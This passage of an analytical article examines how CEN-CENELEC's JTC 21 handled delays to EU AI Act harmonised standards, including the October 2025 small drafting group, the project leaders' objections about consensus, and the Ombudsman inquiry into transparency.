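Drafting the quality management standard took about a year, from the start of the project to the agreement in October 2025. The period from the Enquiry to the end of the Formal Vote took another 32 weeks. Direct publication could have removed up to 20 of those weeks, but the standard met the target without it.

Skipping the Formal Vote could have made more difference to the risk management draft. If the draft moves as fast after its Enquiry as EN 18286 did, its vote will close on 17 December 2026 and the standard will come out in late January 2027, just after the target period. Direct publication could have produced a standard between mid-September and mid-October 2026, in time to meet the target.

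But the risk management draft was already about 64 weeks late when its Enquiry opened, and direct publication could have recovered at most about 20 of those weeks. Even then, providers would not have been able to fully apply the standard until another draft, on logging, transparency and human oversight, was also finished, because the Enquiry text includes parts of that draft as requirements.

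## The small drafting group and the dispute over consensus

In the other October measure, the Technical Boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. Each draft would go to the responsible working group "for information and final comments" and then to Enquiry. CEN-CENELEC described the group's task as "timely technical consolidation".

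Normally the working group settles the text, which can be slow. WG2, for example, had to deal with more than 400 requests to reopen points in the risk management draft. A small group could avoid much of that work, but some of the people in charge of the drafts thought it would also bypass the process that produces consensus.

The number of drafting groups the Boards wanted is unclear. CEN-CENELEC announced one group, while ETUC reported a request for "small drafting groups". A single group finishing six standards would give a few people far more influence than a separate team for each draft would.

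### Which six drafts?

CEN-CENELEC did not name the six drafts. According to CMS, the fast-tracked work concerned trustworthiness, datasets and bias. The trustworthiness standard has two parts, so CMS's list accounts for four of the six. Working Group 4 is responsible for both trustworthiness drafts and Working Group 3 for the other two.

The remaining two are a matter of elimination. The JTC 21 secretariat's September 2025 slides, which the Council of the European Union circulated, list nine drafts if the trustworthiness parts count separately. WG2 finished the quality management draft on the day the Boards' meeting began. The cybersecurity group had also completed its discussions by November and shared its text with the Commission. Without those two and risk management, six are left:

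| Draft | Working group | Position in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1, logging, transparency and human oversight | 4 | Committee ballot starting; Enquiry planned for 23 January 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2, accuracy and robustness | 4 | Committee ballot starting; Enquiry planned for 11 February 2026 |
| Datasets | 3 | Working draft expected in late 2025 or early 2026 |
| Bias | 3 | Working draft expected in late 2025 or early 2026 |
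| prEN 18281, computer vision | 3 | Working draft open for comment until 17 December |
| Conformity assessment framework | 2 | Draft expected in December; Enquiry planned by February 2026 |

The match could be a coincidence. JTC 21 had a second computer vision draft, on taxonomy, and the cybersecurity draft soon needed extensive rewriting. CMS's description directly supports only the first four.

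The risk management draft was probably not among the six. It was late enough to qualify, but CMS did not mention it, and WG2 was still working through the reconsideration requests itself in November and December. If the small group had taken over the draft, WG2 would have had only final comments to make.

### The project leaders' letter

On 23 October 2025, the day CEN and CENELEC announced the measures, the regulatory news service MLex published a letter in which the leaders of several AI standards asked the two bodies to bring back the consensus-building process (*Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process*, 2025). The leaders argued that letting a selected group finish the drafts broke the bodies' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation.

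MLex provided the letter to subscribers, but its public summary does not name the signatories or the rules they relied on. The project leaders' warning carries weight because they knew the drafts and their unresolved disputes well, but they also had a stake in the decision, which moved the final drafting away from them.

Just over an hour later, MLex published the official response in *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025). The article described the decision as a departure from the usual consensus-based process. CEN and CENELEC themselves called the measure exceptional but did not accept that they had abandoned consensus, which their statement lists among the principles "at the heart of European standardization".

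The case against the drafting group seems to rest on two premises:

1. Consensus has to form among the experts in the working group.
2. If a selected group writes the text and the working group can make only final comments, that process no longer takes place.

If both are true, a standard produced this way breaks the rules.

### Where consensus has to form

Under CEN-CENELEC's internal regulations, the chair of the technical committee, where national delegations make the decisions, must seek unanimity and then consensus. The clause on working groups sets no consensus test or voting threshold, and makes them responsible for drafting to the committee's tasks and timetable. The regulations therefore do not quite support the idea that consensus belongs to the working group. A draft could divide its working group and still win consensus among the national delegations.

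But the project leaders have a good argument from the same rules, which require the convenor and the working group to agree that a draft has enough support before it goes to the committee. The definition of consensus also calls for an effort to reconcile conflicting arguments during the process, in addition to an absence of sustained opposition at the end.

It would be hard to do all of that in the committee. Under the rules, committees should work by correspondence as far as possible and meet only when the documents are well advanced, and each country should send no more than three delegates. The detailed arguments about wording therefore have to happen earlier, among people who know the subject. Most of the work of reaching consensus happens in the working group, even if that is not where consensus formally counts.

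### What final comments leave out

In a hypothetical dispute over the bias draft, some experts want providers to measure error rates for combinations of characteristics, such as older women, while others think separate figures for age and sex are enough. In a working group, an expert who finds the clause too weak can keep objecting, suggest a compromise and win others over. The convenor then has to judge whether the text has enough support.

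Under the October measure, the small group chooses the wording and the expert can comment on it. CEN-CENELEC's announcement does not require the small group to accept the comment or discuss it with the working group. The expert can then try to persuade a national body to raise the point at Enquiry. If the draft then skips the Formal Vote, that comment will not be addressed until the next version.

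The two October measures are more worrying together than separately. The committee could make up for inadequate working group discussion by repairing the text after the Enquiry, and deferring Enquiry comments would matter less if the experts had already debated the text thoroughly. A draft that takes both shortcuts could be published without thorough discussion at either stage.

The rules on smaller groups also raise doubts. CEN-CENELEC's regulations provide for editing committees to check language and presentation, but these committees "may not re-open technical discussions". A group that finishes a draft with unresolved technical disputes has to make technical choices, so it can't rely on the provision for editing committees.

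An ad hoc group fits better, since committees can set one up informally for preparatory tasks, using experts appointed by national members or by organisations with observer status. Drafting a text for the working group to debate is clearly preparatory, but producing a nearly final text is harder to describe that way. JTC 21 could also create a formal working group with a specific task and a deadline. Experts already active in JTC 21 would normally have the necessary appointments, but it is unclear under either route who should choose among them.

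The strongest argument against the claim that the Boards broke the rules is that they have the power to decide "all matters concerning the organization, working procedures, coordination and planning" of standards work and are responsible for carrying it out quickly. These provisions appear in the January 2026 edition of the rules, but its list of essential changes from the 2025 edition includes no substantive change to them.

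Such broad powers almost certainly allow the Boards to ask for a small drafting group. It's less clear whether they allow the Boards to remove the working group's say over whether a draft has enough support. If the working group kept that say and the committee approved each draft for Enquiry, the measure probably complied with the rules. But if "for information" meant that the working group could no longer hold a draft back, the project leaders had a much stronger case.

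### How CEN and CENELEC defended the group

CEN and CENELEC replied that working groups would still see the drafts and that the Enquiry would remain open to everyone. But an open Enquiry does little to fix a bad clause if no one addresses the comments until after publication.

They also said they had consulted the Annex III organisations and "institutional partners" before deciding. CEN-CENELEC did not report what these organisations thought, including whether they agreed. Organisations with partner status can send a non-voting observer to the Technical Boards, but the Boards can also hold members-only sessions.

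European Commission officials told JTC 21 in Copenhagen that the Commission backed the decision. The Commission was hardly neutral, since it wanted the standards sooner and had been pressing for something like the October package. In its reply to the European Ombudsman, it wrote that it had urged CEN and CENELEC to act on the problems in JTC 21.

There is still a good practical argument for a small group. Large committees are bad at writing clear technical text, and JTC 21 had many experts who had never drafted a standard. A few experienced people can remove contradictions and propose wording, though the value of this depends on the larger group being able to reject what they propose.

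The ordinary method also worked in WG2, which reached unanimous agreement on quality management and finished its risk management draft two months after the Boards met. But both drafts were well advanced by October, while the datasets and bias groups did not yet have a working draft.

### The chair's plan and what followed

ETUC reported in November 2025 that the chair of JTC 21 had prepared an implementation plan that took the experts' concerns into account. The chair worked on it with the convenors and project leaders, so people in the same position as the letter's signatories helped decide how to apply the measure. The plan's contents do not seem to be public.

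The following month's newsletter suggests that the working groups kept a substantial role. ETUC reported that JTC 21 was launching internal committee ballots on both trustworthiness drafts. The ballots presumably asked national members whether the drafts were ready for Enquiry, which would be a stronger check than final comments alone. The computer vision draft was out for consultation, and WG2 had relaunched the editorial team for conformity assessment.

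This looks more like several small teams working within the existing structure than one group taking over six standards. But ETUC did not attribute any of these steps to the plan, and there is no public account of who joined the drafting group or which disputes it settled.

The effect on speed is also uncertain. ETUC wrote in December that work on the trustworthiness drafts was speeding up significantly. But prEN 18229-1, which JTC 21 expected to send to Enquiry on 23 January 2026, only reached that stage on 28 May. The delay of almost 18 weeks is about as long as the Formal Vote stage that the other October measure allowed JTC 21 to skip.

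Some of the delay may have come from the Commission's new check before each Enquiry rather than from the drafting. The risk management draft also waited months after WG2 finished it and entered Enquiry only three weeks before prEN 18229-1. It is impossible to tell how much time the small group saved without knowing when it finished.

The late start made direct publication much more important for prEN 18229-1. A 12-week Enquiry would have ended on 20 August, and the 18-week Formal Vote stage would have ended on 24 December 2026, even if the working group had needed no time to resolve comments. The draft therefore had almost no chance of meeting the fourth-quarter target under the ordinary procedure. It was one of the drafts most likely to have gone through the small group, and it now needed direct publication as well.

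The datasets and bias drafts were further behind. In November, ETUC tentatively expected working drafts of both in December. By the next newsletter, it expected them in late 2025 or early 2026. Two months after the Boards' decision, drafters were still writing the basic text of both, so a faster way to approve finished drafts could not yet help.

### Who gets to take part

The project leaders complained that experts inside JTC 21 were losing their role in building consensus. Civil society groups had already complained that these experts were unrepresentative. The two problems are separate, since a working group dominated by large companies could still reach full consensus, and including a consumer advocate in a small drafting group would not ensure that it considered everyone else's objections.

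Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, took the second complaint to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. In her letter opening the inquiry, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked about the Commission's oversight of the two standards bodies. The group had complained on 16 July 2025 and the inquiry began on 26 September, according to the case record accompanying the European Commission's reply (2026). Both dates were before the October decision, so the complaint was not a response to the drafting group.

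Corporate Europe Observatory argued that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting and that the public should be able to see who writes the standards. It based the second claim on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in access to them. The group wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and open the minutes and working documents of JTC 21 to the public.

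The European Commission responded by citing a survey of JTC 21 participants in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. This is weak evidence against the complaint. The results are on an internal platform, and "independents" could include consultants with corporate clients, whose interests the complainant wanted disclosed. The Commission has no official figures of its own, and the platform's membership list shows only which national body appointed each expert.

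Its objection to copying the rules for its own expert groups is more convincing. Those rules require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. If JTC 21 applied them, it would exclude companies that provide AI systems and lose much of the technical knowledge it needs. That is a reason not to ban people with commercial interests, but it doesn't justify keeping their affiliations secret.

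The Annex III organisations do have influence. Small Business Standards (SBS), which represents small firms, convenes WG2. ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. ECOS, which represents environmental interests, mainly follows the work from a distance. However, convening WG2 would have given small firms little control over the drafts on trustworthiness, datasets and bias, which belong to other groups.

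Money also affects who can take part. EU operating grants average €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for ETUC, but these cover all their standards work, not only AI. The Commission's evaluation of the standardisation system found that long procedures and the cost of participation were among the main difficulties for Annex III organisations. A faster process could help them by reducing the number of meetings they have to attend. But choosing a small group from experts who are already active favours organisations that could afford to send people regularly.

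In its newsletters, which a JTC 21 task group reviews, ETUC reported the experts' concerns and the chair's response without taking a side on the October measures. Its account of the Copenhagen meeting, published by CEN and CENELEC, mentions the measures to speed up the work but does not criticise them. ANEC focused on the content of the standards and released a checklist in October 2025 for judging whether they protect fundamental rights.

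### The Ombudsman's decision

In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of 30 April 2026, the Ombudsman told the Commission that its answers had clarified its monitoring role but that important questions about transparency remained. The Court had ruled on access to approved standards but not on access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Commission maintained that drafts and working papers are not part of EU law, because a standard has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal.

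Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to increase civil society participation. She still asked for more openness, and the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that request two days later.

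The Ombudsman's decision clears the Commission but does not cover the drafting group, because the Ombudsman investigates EU institutions and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations. Publishing minutes and a list of participants would still help settle the dispute over consensus, because they could show who finished the six drafts and whether the working groups were able to change them.
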